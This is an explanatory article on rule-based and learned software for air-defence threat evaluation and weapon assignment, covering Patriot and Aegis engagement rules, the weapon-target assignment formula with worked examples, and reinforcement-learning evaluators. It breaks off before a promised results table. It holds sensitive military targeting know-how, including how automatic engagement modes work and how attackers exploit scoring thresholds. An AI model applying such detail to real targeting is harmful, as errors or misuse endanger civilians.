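# Rule-based and learned threat evaluation and weapon assignment in military command and control

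## What does a command-and-control system do when it evaluates threats and assigns weapons?

Command and control means directing military forces by gathering information, deciding what to do, and passing orders to units. A command-and-control system comprises the people, procedures, equipment and communications for that work. In air defence, much of the work consists of threat evaluation and weapon assignment. Threat evaluation means judging whether a detected object can do harm and whether its operators intend it to, then ranking such objects by danger. Weapon assignment means deciding which available weapon, if any, to use against each threat. Crews often have very little time for either task, so armed forces use software for part of the work.

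For decades, the software that evaluates threats and assigns weapons has followed rules that people wrote in advance. Militaries are now testing and fielding software that learns from data instead. Both take in much the same information and produce the same outputs, a ranked list of threats and a proposal for dealing with them.

### From detection to decision

Roux and van Vuuren (2007) complain in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* that developers typically keep the inner workings of these systems secret. Their review of ground-based air defence nevertheless sets out the whole sequence of threat evaluation and weapon assignment, which can be illustrated with one aircraft approaching a defended airfield.

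A radar receives echoes from an aircraft, and its processing joins successive echoes into a sensor track. Other sensors may have their own tracks of the same aircraft, and track-management software fuses them all into one system track, a continuously updated record of the aircraft's position, speed, heading and identity. From here on, "track" means this fused record. If the fusion fails, one aircraft can appear as two, or two as one, and every later step uses the wrong record.

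Identification comes next. An operator called the air picture manager checks whether the aircraft is following the airspace rules in force and whether it has answered an "identification friend or foe" interrogation, a radio challenge to which friendly transponders reply with a code. A missing reply is only weak evidence that the aircraft is hostile, since a friendly transponder may be broken or switched off. The manager can then change the track's entries for hostility, aircraft type and number of aircraft. Typically, only tracks labeled "hostile" or "unknown" go on to threat evaluation. Roux and van Vuuren want designers to keep identification separate from the evaluation software. This keeps the design clean, but the evaluation software then treats every track it receives as a possible threat and doesn't check whether the label is correct.

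The evaluation software scores the track against each defended asset and places it in a ranked list. The assignment software predicts the aircraft's flight path, estimates how well each weapon could engage it along that path, and proposes pairings. Both results go to the fire control operator. An operator who accepts a proposal sends an engagement order to the crew of the chosen weapon, sometimes after a warning order that lets the crew start tracking. The crew replies that it will or cannot comply, then reports tracking, firing and the outcome. If the aircraft survives, it stays on the list, and the operator must decide again with fewer missiles and less time.

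The chain of command and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom force may be used, determine who may give the order. Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the joint force commander normally delegates the authority to identify, commit forces and engage. In a region without active conflict, the area air defence commander may be the only person with authority to engage inbound threats in friendly airspace. Once hostilities are imminent or under way, that authority may move down to regional or sector commanders because there is little time to engage a missile. The US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* cites an April 2023 edition of the joint doctrine, so the current wording may differ.

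The machine's share in the decision also varies. Roux and van Vuuren use a scale by the human-factors researcher Endsley that has five settings:

- Manual: the human does everything.
- Advisory: the computer suggests options and the human chooses and acts.
- Consensual: the computer recommends one option and carries it out if the human agrees.
- Monitored: the computer acts unless the human vetoes.
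- Fully automated: the computer acts without any human part in the decision.

Roux and van Vuuren were writing for South African doctrine, which required the operator to send each engagement order by hand. Ships often ran their systems fully automatically, since a ship defending itself protects one asset and expects mainly missiles. A ground-based system guards several assets that lie far apart and differ in priority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow automated aids for managing sensors and pairing weapons with targets, so that operators can "manage by exception", stepping in only where something looks wrong. They add that automated systems can make mistakes, and they rely on operators to use sound judgement under the rules of engagement to prevent friendly fire.

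### Capability and intent

How threatening a tracked object is depends on its capability and intent. Capability is its ability to damage a defended asset, which depends on factors including the weapons and sensors it carries, its distance from the asset, and the size and make-up of its formation. Intent is the will to do that damage. For example, a neutral country's fighter on patrol is highly capable of damaging the asset but has no intent to do so.

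Roux and van Vuuren call capability rather straightforward to assess. That is true as long as the system has the right aircraft type, but the type recorded in the track rests on someone's judgement. Intent is harder to assess because no sensor measures it. The software has to infer it from the aircraft's speed, heading and height relative to the asset, its pattern of manoeuvres, signs of deception, and emissions from a fire-control radar (the kind that guides weapons).

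Their review gives three reasons why the inference about intent is weak. First, the evidence may come from last week's intelligence report or from another aircraft a hundred kilometres away, whereas evidence about an aircraft's position is found nearby, because physics limits how far it can have moved since the last echo. Second, nobody can list beforehand everything that might count as evidence of intent, so the reasoning resembles detective work and is hard to codify. Third, nobody has a good model of how intentions cause behaviour.

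An airliner approaching a civil airport beside an air base descends toward the base, heading almost straight at it. An attacking aircraft might do the same, and a pilot who knows which signs the defenders look for can deliberately fly like an airliner. More accurate radar does not solve this problem, because both aircraft may produce the same track.

### The assignment problem

Once the evaluation has put a number on each threat, assignment becomes a problem in mathematics. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, trace research on it to the 1950s, and Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, still starts from the same formula. Choose the assignments x so as to minimise

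$$\sum_{i} V_i \prod_{j} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here i indexes the threats and j the weapon types. V_i is the value of threat i, which in air defence can be read as the damage expected if it gets through. The kill probability p_ij is the estimated chance that one weapon of type j destroys threat i, so 1 − p_ij is the chance that the threat survives one shot. x_ij is the number of weapons of type j to fire at threat i. It must be a non-negative whole number, and the total for each type cannot exceed the stock. Multiplying the survival chances for all shots at a threat gives the probability that it survives them all. Multiplying that probability by V_i and summing over all threats gives the expected remaining damage.

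Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if shots succeed or fail independently. If one burst of jamming defeats two missiles together, the true chance of survival is higher than the product.

A small example with invented numbers shows what the formula does. Threat A has value 10 and threat B has value 8. In clear weather, weapon 1 has a kill probability of 0.8 against A and 0.7 against B, and weapon 2 has a kill probability of 0.7 against A and 0.2 against B. Each weapon can fire once.

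| Weapon 1 fires at | Weapon 2 fires at | Expected damage from A | Expected damage from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 | 8.4 |
| B | A | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 | 5.4 |
| A | A | 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| B | B | 10.0 | 8 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.9 | 11.9 |

An operator in a hurry might well assign the best weapon to the worst threat and then move down the list, which Roux and van Vuuren call the threat-by-threat approach. This assigns weapon 1 to A and weapon 2 to B, for an expected damage of 8.4. Swapping the weapons reduces the expected damage to 5.4, because weapon 2 is nearly as good as weapon 1 against A but almost useless against B. Finding the better assignment requires considering both threats together, which is the multi-threat approach.

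Ahuja and colleagues describe a popular and slightly more sophisticated shortcut that repeatedly makes whichever single assignment improves the total most. Here the largest first improvement is weapon 1 against A, worth 8 points, and the procedure again ends at 8.4, missing the best answer. It always finds the best answer when all weapons are identical, but these weapons differ.

The best assignment also depends on what the commander asks for. Norkin adds a term for the cost of the weapons used, and a condition that certain targets must be destroyed with at least a given probability. If the commander requires at least a 75% chance of destroying A, the 5.4 assignment is ruled out, because Weapon 2 alone has only a 70% chance. The best remaining assignment is the 8.4 one, which raises expected damage by 3 points.

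With two weapons and two threats, there are nine possible assignments, counting each weapon's option to hold fire, and a person can check them all. With 20 different weapons and 20 threats, there are about 3 × 10²⁶. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that deciding whether any assignment keeps expected damage at or below a given level is an NP-complete problem. Anyone can check a proposed assignment quickly, but no known method answers the question for every case without the computing time growing explosively as the numbers of weapons and threats rise. A fast method for this problem would also yield fast methods for thousands of others that still lack one after decades of research.

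That describes the worst case, and in practice designers worry about it less than one might expect. On a 2003 desktop computer, Ahuja and colleagues needed about 16 hours to find a provably best assignment for 80 weapons and 80 targets. Their approximate method took under a fifth of a second on the same problem and came within 0.0003% of the best value. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports exact solutions in seconds for problems that used to take hours, and a method that scales to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop.

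Speed of calculation is therefore no longer the main obstacle, at least for this basic form of the problem. Ahuja and colleagues drew their target values and kill probabilities at random because the real data are classified. Their tests measure how fast a method finds the best answer for given inputs, but not whether an air defence unit would have accurate values to enter.

The formula also covers a single round of firing. In the dynamic version of the problem, the defender fires some weapons, checks the result, and decides on the next round. Two shots with a kill probability of 0.7 each destroy the target with probability 0.91, whether the defender fires them together or fires the second only if the first misses. Waiting uses 1.3 shots on average instead of 2, but a defender facing a fast missile may not have time to wait.

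### When the evaluation is wrong

Now suppose that B is an airliner. Its correct threat value is 0, so the best assignment is to fire both weapons at A, which leaves an expected damage of 0.6. If the evaluation has wrongly given B a value of 8, the optimiser still proposes the assignment with a calculated expected damage of 5.4. Weapon 1 fires at B, with a 70% chance of shooting down the airliner. Only weapon 2 fires at A, so the expected damage from A rises from 0.6 to 3.0.

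The opposite error is also harmful. If B is an attacker but the evaluation has scored it 0, both weapons fire at A and B arrives untouched. The true expected damage is 8.6, but the software calculates 0.6 because it uses the same wrong score. That low figure can falsely reassure an operator.

A small error in a threat's value may do no harm, because an error matters only if it moves the value past the point where the assignment switches. With A's value fixed at 10, the optimiser sends both weapons against A if B's value is below about 3.4, and sends weapon 1 against B if it is above that. Valuing B at 5 rather than 8 therefore leads to the same assignment. The switching point depends on the other threats and weapons present.

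The formula has another weakness that better scores would not fix. If the system sets a threat's value by multiplying the damage it could do by the probability that it is hostile, an aircraft that could do 16 points of damage and has an even chance of being an airliner scores 8. An aircraft that is certainly hostile and could do 8 points of damage gets the same score, though no commander would regard the two as the same. Giving a known airliner a value of 0 removes the reason to fire at it but does not forbid firing or penalize hitting it. The rules of engagement therefore have to be separate conditions that bar certain assignments whatever their score. Roux and van Vuuren list compliance with these rules among the requirements of weapon assignment, along with the characteristics of the weapons and the limits set by the environment.

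### Rules, optimisers and learned systems

Three kinds of software can do parts of this work. A rule-based system follows conditions and thresholds written in advance. For example, a rule might move an unidentified aircraft up the threat list if it is below a certain height and approaching the airfield. An optimiser searches for the best assignment under a stated objective, such as the formula above, and need not learn anything. A learned system makes decisions using parameters, which are numbers its developers fitted to data or to simulated trials. Some learned systems keep adjusting these numbers in service. Real systems mix the three kinds. A learned classifier might estimate an aircraft's type from its radar returns, a set of rules might turn type, speed and heading into a threat score and exclude whatever the rules of engagement forbid, and an optimiser might then pair weapons with the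 remaining threats. The label "AI-enabled" does not specify which of these steps depend on data, and that determines where to look for errors.

### The same tasks outside air defence

The formula can also apply to surface targets and to weapons other than missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) lists aircraft, surface-to-air missiles, guns, electromagnetic warfare and sensors among the means of air defence. It also describes attacks on the enemy's airfields, launchers, fuel and command posts, which aim to stop aircraft and missiles before they take off. For such a strike, V_i is the value of destroying a target, and planners have to judge which targets matter before they match aircraft and munitions to them. The result is a course of action, a proposed plan for which forces do what, when and against which target.

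For jammers, p_ij becomes the chance that jamming makes the threat miss. For sensors, it becomes the chance of detecting an object, and the sum measures what the defender can expect to leave undetected. The independence assumption needs to be checked again for each use, since the same hill may block two sensors.

These allocations also compete with one another. The U.S. Air Force notes that aircraft can switch between defensive and offensive missions as conditions change. A fighter held back to intercept bombers cannot escort a strike on the bombers' airfield, so the best plan for air defence alone may be a poor one for the force as a whole.

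## How does a rule-based system reach its decision?

The simplest rule-based systems apply rules of the form "if this is true of the track, then do that" to each track. More elaborate systems add up points, measure the degree to which a condition is met, or pass the ranked threats to an optimiser. Public documents describe two fielded systems in enough detail to show how this works: the US Navy's Aegis, a combat system for warships, and the US Army's Patriot, a mobile missile system that defends ground forces and important sites.

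### If-then rules

The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as an automated command and weapons control system that covers everything "from detection to kill". Operators control its main programs through "doctrine statements". The Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* says these statements "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions". Here is an invented example: if a track is unidentified, is within 40 km of the ship and is closing faster than 250 m/s, assign a missile to it. Another statement could use the same conditions but only sound an alert. How much the system does automatically therefore depends partly on the statements the crew has written.

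Aegis was the first US Navy system capable of a fully automatic reaction to intense air attack, but crews do not have to run it fully automatically. A general Navy specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. It also requires the manuals to explain how crews insert doctrine by hand to "adjust and select" the automated reactions.

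For Patriot, the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) gives far more detail, though only about the system as it was then. Whether the software could engage a track automatically depended on the track's identity and on the "weapons control status" in force where it was flying:

| Identity | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | No | No | No |
| Unknown | No | No | Yes |
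| Hostile | No | Yes | Yes |

Higher headquarters directed the overall status, and crews could assign smaller zones their own status. An unknown aircraft that crossed from a "tight" zone into a "free" one became eligible for automatic engagement, even though nothing about the aircraft had changed. The system used "tight" by default. An operator could still engage a hostile track manually in a "hold" zone.

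### Weighted scores

Rules that test a single condition work poorly when each piece of evidence, such as a missing identification reply, is weak. Patriot's software therefore scored each track by comparing its location, speed, identification reply and jamming with criteria entered beforehand. A track gained points for meeting a friendly criterion, such as flying in a safe-passage corridor, and lost points for meeting a hostile one, such as entering prohibited airspace. Every few seconds, the software used the total to classify the track as friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile.

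A valid reply in Mode 4, a coded military identification signal, made the track a "true friend" regardless of its point total, even if an operator had already labelled it hostile.

An invented score shows how such a system behaves. This one counts toward danger, and a track becomes eligible for engagement at 9 points.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Inbound heading | 3 |
| No identification reply | 3 |
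| Off the air corridor | 2 |
| Speed above 300 m/s | 2 |

An inbound aircraft that is off the corridor and does not reply is eligible at 301 m/s, where it scores 10, but not at 299 m/s, where it scores 8.

The score is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Investigators can replay a recorded track and get the same result if they also have the settings in force at the time. They can read the reason for the result from the four entries. A commander can also set a firm limit. For instance, raising the threshold to 11 rules out every engagement, because no aircraft can score more than 10.

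But a readable score can still mislead the people who adjust it. At a threshold of 9, an aircraft must meet all four conditions, since missing any one leaves at most 8 points, so the different weights have no effect on eligibility. At 8, an inbound aircraft that doesn't reply needs only one of the other two conditions. At 7, any three conditions are enough, so a fast inbound aircraft off the corridor is eligible even if it has given a valid friendly reply. A commander who lowers the threshold from 9 to 7 to catch more attackers may not notice that such an aircraft has become eligible. A separate rule that exempts any aircraft with a valid reply, like Patriot's rule for Mode 4, prevents it from becoming eligible.

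The other drawback is the sudden change at 300 m/s. A difference of 2 m/s is almost no evidence of a pilot's intent, yet here it determines whether the aircraft is eligible. An attacker who learns the limit can fly at 295 m/s, which is one reason to keep such values secret. The Army left Patriot's point values out of the public manual and put them in a classified one. An aircraft whose speed wavers around the limit also moves in and out of eligibility. Designers can prevent this by using two limits, so that a track gains the speed points above 305 m/s and loses them only below 295 m/s. The result then depends on the track's recent history as well as its current speed.

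Someone also has to choose the weights. Taşdemir and Atan (2026), in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, collected 26 criteria from 56 earlier studies and gave each a weight. Distance from the air defence system gets 0.133, speed 0.130 and altitude 0.103. Each weight equals the criterion's share of all the uses they counted, so it measures how often researchers chose that criterion. They may have chosen it more because it is easy to measure than because it indicates danger well. The status of the target's fire-control radar gets only 0.014, about a tenth of the weight for distance, although an active fire-control radar is among the more direct signs of an attack.

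When Taşdemir and Atan asked 38 experts to rank 20 types of target, the rankings differed so much that the researchers worked with averages and medians. A rule-based score applies one set of judgements consistently, including those that experts dispute.

### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy logic replaces a yes-or-no condition with a degree between 0 and 1. Suppose "fast" has degree 0 at 250 m/s and rises evenly to 1 at 350 m/s. An aircraft at 299 m/s is then fast to degree 0.49, and one at 301 m/s to degree 0.51. These degrees are not probabilities, so 0.49 does not mean a 49% chance that the aircraft is fast.

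If the score above multiplies its two speed points by this degree, the two aircraft score 8.98 and 9.02. This puts them almost level on a ranked list, as it should. However, the threshold is still 9, so only the faster aircraft is eligible. Fuzzy scoring makes the ranking smoother, but any yes-or-no decision based on the score still has to change at some cutoff.

A full fuzzy system combines graded conditions through rules. In a common method, "and" takes the lower of two degrees and "or" takes the higher. Say the aircraft is "close" to degree 0.8, and the developers have written two rules:

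- If the aircraft is close and fast, its threat is 9.
- If it is not close or not fast, its threat is 3.

At 299 m/s, the first rule applies to degree 0.49 and the second to degree 0.51. The weighted average is 0.49 × 9 + 0.51 × 3 = 5.94. At 301 m/s it is 6.06. Every step is still deterministic and can be inspected.

The difficulty is the number of rules, which grows with the number of criteria, as Taşdemir and Atan note. If each criterion has three grades, such as low, medium and high, five criteria give 243 combinations, ten give 59,049, and all 26 of their criteria would give about 2.5 trillion. The largest fuzzy systems in their survey use 18 criteria, which would give about 387 million combinations at three grades each. No expert can consider that many combinations one by one, so broad rules have to cover many situations that nobody has examined.

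### From a ranked list to a launch

Once Patriot's software had identified a track and found it eligible, it checked which defended assets the track threatened. Each asset had a priority from 1, the most important, to 8. A threat took the priority of the most important asset it endangered. The software also calculated the time left to launch by subtracting the missile's flight time from the time the target needed to reach the asset. If a target would arrive in 60 seconds and the missile needed 35, the crew had 25 seconds to launch. A negative result meant that the target could reach the asset before the missile reached the target.

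The battery's list started with targets that the operator had already ordered engaged, followed by the rest in order of asset priority. Among targets with the same priority, those with less than 10 seconds left came first, then those that a missile could reach soonest, and finally those for which it was already too late. The software recalculated the order every second.

The priorities only ranked the assets. An asset with priority 2 was more important than one with priority 6, but not three times as important, and changing the 6 to a 3 made no difference. An optimiser that minimises expected damage needs values that show how much worse one loss is than another, because it has to weigh a likely loss of one asset against a less likely loss of another.

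In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software recommended an order for the engagements, and the operator had to command each one. In automatic mode, it launched without a command, which corresponds to the "monitored" setting on Endsley's scale. Before launching, it waited until the predicted intercept point lay where the kill probability was acceptable. The target also had to stay on the list for an "operator override time", which crews could set from 0 to 30 seconds.

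In 1987, long before Patriot's friendly-fire accidents of 2003, the U.S. Army preferred automatic mode because it expected future air attacks to be intense. The Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) allowed the operator to override any automatic engagement decision, but with an override time of zero, the operator was not guaranteed any time to do so.

The software challenged the aircraft once more just before launch. A valid Mode 4 reply cancelled the engagement, and certain other valid replies put it on hold. If the interrogation equipment was unavailable, the software skipped the check and continued the engagement. A designer had to choose this behavior in advance, and a more cautious one might have made the software wait for the operator.

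An optimiser can replace the priority list. In *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework for Threat Evaluation*, Truter (2016) built a simulated ground-based system that uses fixed formulas to score each aircraft on measures such as its distance, course and altitude. An optimiser then uses these scores as the threat values in the assignment formula and proposes the resulting assignment to a human operator.

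Truter also used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate assignments, combines and randomly alters them, and retains the better ones. Although the algorithm does not learn, the random changes can make it non-deterministic, so two runs on the same data may propose different assignments unless the developers fix the sequence of random numbers.

Optimisers are also harder to explain than lists. In the two-weapon example of the previous section, the best assignment used the better weapon against the lesser threat. No single rule accounts for that choice, so an operator who asks why can only compare the total expected damage, 5.4 points against 8.4.

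### Fire, look, fire again

An optimiser can respond to the results of earlier shots without learning. In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) study how a defender with a fixed number of shots per round should divide them among the surviving threats. They model this as a Markov decision process, a series of decisions in which what happens next depends only on the present situation (here, the set of surviving threats) and the action taken.

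An invented example shows what looking is worth. A defender has four shots for two threats, and each shot has a kill probability of 0.7. Firing two shots at each threat without looking destroys both with probability 0.91 × 0.91, or about 83%. Suppose instead that the defender fires one shot at each threat and looks:

- With probability 0.49, both threats are gone.
- With probability 0.42, one survives, and two more shots destroy it with probability 0.91.
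- With probability 0.09, both survive, and one shot at each destroys both with probability 0.49.

The total is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.49, or about 92%. The defender also fires about three shots on average instead of four.

The best way to divide the shots depends on the objective. Chen and colleagues consider three: clearing all threats as quickly as possible, maximising the chance of clearing them by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible on threats already destroyed. Calculating the best plan for every possible set of surviving threats soon becomes too slow, so they test simple policies.

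One of these policies spreads the shots evenly over the surviving threats and doesn't need kill probabilities. It is optimal for all three objectives if the threats are equally hard to destroy, or if the defender has only two shots per round. When some threats are harder to destroy than others, it can fall short of the optimum, especially if every threat must be destroyed by a deadline. If the number of shots per round grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, the policy's average time to destroy them all stays within a fixed number of rounds of the optimum. Other policies use the kill probabilities to choose the assignment that most improves the objective in the current round, and these came close to the optimum in the team's numerical tests.

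The best first round concentrates on the harder of two threats when the deadline is distant. This is likely because the harder threat may need many attempts, while a few shots in a later round will probably deal with the easier one.

None of these policies changes its parameters. The feedback only updates the list of surviving threats. If each shot has a 0.7 probability of killing a threat, three in a row should miss less than 3% of the time. A human operator who saw this happen might suspect jamming, but the model would still use 0.7 for the fourth shot. A system that learned in service might revise that estimate.

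The model also assumes that the defender always knows which threats have survived, but real systems cannot rely on this. When contact with a Patriot missile ended at the expected moment of intercept, the software marked the target as a probable kill. If nothing confirmed a kill or a miss within a set time, it recorded a miss and considered the target for engagement again. This rule risked wasting a missile on a destroyed target so that the system would not ignore one that had survived.

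### Fixed rules, uncertain inputs

A deterministic system always produces the same output from the same input. Its decisions can still be wrong, because the inputs are measurements and estimates, which may be inaccurate.

The aircraft in the earlier example is flying at 299 m/s. If the error in its measured speed has a standard deviation of 5 m/s, about 42% of the measurements will be above 300 m/s. The software scores each of those readings at 10, as its rules require, and the aircraft becomes eligible although its true speed is below the limit.

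The aircraft's measured position can also be wrong. The U.S. Army warned Patriot crews about errors in the radar's measurements and in its placement and alignment. If a radar points one degree off, an aircraft 60 km away appears about a kilometre from its true position. That error could make an airliner appear to be outside its corridor and add two points to the invented score.

The kill probabilities are also estimates. If the true value in the firing example is 0.5 rather than 0.7, the same policy clears both threats 69% of the time, but the software still calculates 92%.

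### Who changes the rules

Rule-based systems change often, and some changes take effect within seconds. In the Patriot of 1987, different people controlled different parts of the rules:

| What changes | Who changes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement mode, weapons control status, choice of point set | Officers and operators at the consoles; higher headquarters directs the weapons control status | During operations, by switch or menu |
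| Corridors, zones, defended assets and their priorities | Battalion operations staff prepare the data; crews load it | Before operations; crews can also switch entries on and off during them |
| Software | Developers, with operational testing before fielding | With a new release |

Crews could not alter the individual point values, but they could choose among three complete sets, designed for peacetime, increased alert and wartime. Changing the set could change how the system identified an aircraft, even if the aircraft kept flying the same way. The U.S. Army advised all batteries to use the same set, because otherwise they might identify the same aircraft differently and leave the battalion to resolve the conflicts.

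Quick changes depend on the judgement of whoever has authority at the time. A battalion officer who opens a "weapons free" zone can make every unknown aircraft inside it eligible for automatic engagement, without any new test of the software. The software's response is predictable, but the officer may not have considered which aircraft will enter the zone.

New software takes longer. Patriot's eighth post-deployment build, PDB-8, included changes to how the system distinguishes friend from enemy. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported in fiscal year 2018 that data from the build's initial operational test had supported the decision to field it. For a new version of Aegis, the Navy planned tests from fiscal year 2020 to 2022.

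Testing does not always finish before a new version enters service. In September 2018, evacuations for Hurricane Florence delayed the first cyber tests of another Aegis version, and DOT&E warned that the Navy might deploy it the following year without any cyber testing.

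## How does a learned system reach its decision?

People set the points and thresholds of a rule-based system directly, but for a learned system they choose the data, the goal and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the parameters. After training, the system reaches a decision mostly by arithmetic. A neural network, for example, multiplies its inputs by its parameters, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function and repeats this over several layers. A model whose parameters are frozen can be as deterministic as a points score. But there may be millions of parameters, and nobody chose them one by one, so reading them seldom shows why one aircraft ranks above another.

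Developers can fit the parameters to past examples, to simulated trials or to huge collections of text.

### Learning from past examples

Supervised learning starts with past cases for which the right answer, called the label, is on record. For threat evaluation, a case might be a track's speed, heading, height and identification reply, with the label "hostile" or "not hostile". For a kill probability, it might be the target's range, speed and manoeuvres at the moment of firing, with the label "hit" or "miss". Training then runs as follows:

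1. Developers divide the cases into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. The program starts with arbitrary parameters and calculates a prediction for a training case.
3. It compares the prediction with the label and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
4. It repeats this many times over the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose between versions and to avoid one that has memorised accidental details.
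5. They measure the chosen version on the test set, which has played no part so far.

The last step is needed because nobody can judge a model by its performance on the data used to build it, according to *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest supervised methods, adds up weighted evidence to get a sum z and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An invented model has a constant, a weight for "no identification reply" and a weight for "off the air corridor", all starting at 0. For an aircraft that shows both signs, the sum is 0 and the predicted probability of hostility is 0.5. If the label is "hostile", the prediction is 0.5 too low. With a step size of 0.1, training adds 0.05 to the constant and to each weight,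 so the sum becomes 0.15 and the prediction rises to 0.54. A harmless aircraft with the same two signs would lower all three numbers. After thousands of cases, they settle where the increases and decreases balance. The result resembles a points table with the points set from data.

### Where the labels come from

Labels for harmless aircraft are plentiful because flight plans and transponder records show what most aircraft were. True hostile examples are few because real attacks are rare, and the outcome often doesn't show what the pilot intended. An aircraft that turned away may have been an attacker giving up or a lost civilian. If the defender shot an aircraft down, investigators may never learn what its pilot intended.

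Developers can fill the gap with exercises, simulations or expert opinion, but the source changes what the label means. Exercise labels record which crews played the enemy, while simulation labels reflect a programmer's assumptions about how an enemy would fly. Expert labels are judgements, and Taşdemir and Atan's experts disagreed widely.

The shortage also distorts the probabilities. Suppose 10 of 10,000 recorded tracks are hostile (invented numbers). A model that labels every track harmless is right 99.9% of the time but misses every attack. Developers can prevent this by repeating the hostile examples until they make up half of the training set, but the model's probabilities then apply to a population in which half of all aircraft are hostile. In that population, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a track is hostile. In the original record, harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones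 by 999 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. An optimiser that multiplies the uncorrected score by the possible damage will overrate the threat about a hundredfold.

Kill probabilities have clearer labels, since testers can usually tell whether a missile hit its target on a test range. But missiles are expensive, so test samples are small. If 14 of 20 test shots hit, the estimate is 0.7, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.85. The targets also fly as the test plan requires. Combat records are more realistic, but they include only the shots that crews chose to take, and crews cannot always tell whether a shot worked.

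### Learning by trial and error

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Eval-PPO*, turned to reinforcement learning because threat evaluation lacks labels. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score instead of a right answer. Their simulator is a tower-defence game on a 10-by-10 board. Up to three monsters appear every four steps and advance on a base, which a single gun tower defends. The game illustrates the four basic terms:

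- **State:** the information available at one moment. Here it consists of 14 numbers: the position, speed and health of up to three monsters, the tower's health and the number of shells left.
- **Action:** what the program can do. The tower decides how many shells to fire, how to divide the damage among them, and their direction and speed.
- **Reward:** a number that the program receives after each step. Killing a monster earns 0.2, for example, and an attack on the base costs 1.
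- **Policy:** the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward expected over the game.

One way to improve a policy is to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Q-learning does this with the update

$$Q := Q + a\,(r + g \max Q' - Q)$$

Q is the current estimate for one action in one state. The step size, a, sets how far a single trial can move the estimate. The reward just received is r. The discount, g, is between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. Max Q′ is the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state.

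Suppose a battery has one missile left and a target is still at long range (again with invented numbers). The estimated value of firing now is 5. In a simulated trial the missile misses, so r = 0. Without a missile, the best value available next is 2. With a = 0.1 and g = 1, the update gives 5 + 0.1 × (0 + 2 − 5), so the estimated value of firing now falls to 4.7. The small value of a keeps one miss from lowering the estimate much, since even a good shot sometimes misses. If the missile hits in the next trial, earning 8 points and ending the trial, the estimate rises to 5.03.

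Over many trials, the estimate stays close to the average result. If 70% of the simulated shots hit, that average is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. If waiting for a closer shot is worth 5.5, the learned policy fires at once. If only half the simulated shots hit, firing is worth 5.0 and the policy waits. The choice depends on the simulator's kill probability rather than a written rule about when to fire, so a wrong probability can produce the wrong policy.

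The program must also try actions that look worse at the time, since otherwise it could never learn that one of them is better. This is harmless in a simulator but would be hard to justify with live missiles.

A table of Q values works only when there are few states. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can also estimate values for states that never came up in training, though those estimates may be poor.

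Sun and colleagues instead used proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly. A policy network gives each action a probability, while a second network, the critic, estimates the reward to expect from the current state. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it turns out worse.

A few lucky games could change such a policy too much, so the method limits the credit given for each change. It compares an action's new probability with its old one. Once the ratio has moved by a set margin in the favoured direction, moving it further earns no more credit. With a margin of 20%, for example, raising an action's probability from 0.30 earns no more credit beyond 0.36. The comparison restarts with each batch of games, so the policy can still change a great deal over a whole training run. The limit keeps training stable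 but does not make the resulting actions safe.

### Two threat evaluators trained in a game

The tower can lock on to at most three monsters. Sun and colleagues wanted a network to choose the three most threatening when more are on the board, without anyone labelling monsters as dangerous.

An additional network, the evaluator, splits the critic's estimate among the monsters. It takes the data for one monster and the tower's health and ammunition, and produces one number. Training adjusts it until the numbers for three monsters add up to the critic's value for the whole state. Afterwards it can score any number of monsters, one at a time. "Threat" here means a monster's share in the expected outcome of the game. Because the shares are added together, the evaluator cannot represent a danger that arises only from a combination of monsters, such as two arriving together when the tower has one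 shell.

For comparison, they wrote a rule that gives all features equal weight after scaling:

$$\text{threat} = \frac{|x|}{5} - \frac{y}{10} + v + h - \frac{H}{3} - \frac{s}{3}$$

Here x and y are the monster's position relative to the tower, v is its speed and h is its health. H is the tower's health and s is the number of shells left. H and s are the same for every monster at a given moment, so they cannot affect which three the rule selects.

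Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Threat Assessment*, used the same game with a simpler rule, which judged monsters by distance alone, and used the critic itself as the evaluator. In both papers, training never put more than three monsters on the board at once, so the tower never had to leave one out. The tests then allowed up to four, five or six. The tower won if the base survived for 200 steps. Each rule and each learned evaluator played 100 games at each setting:

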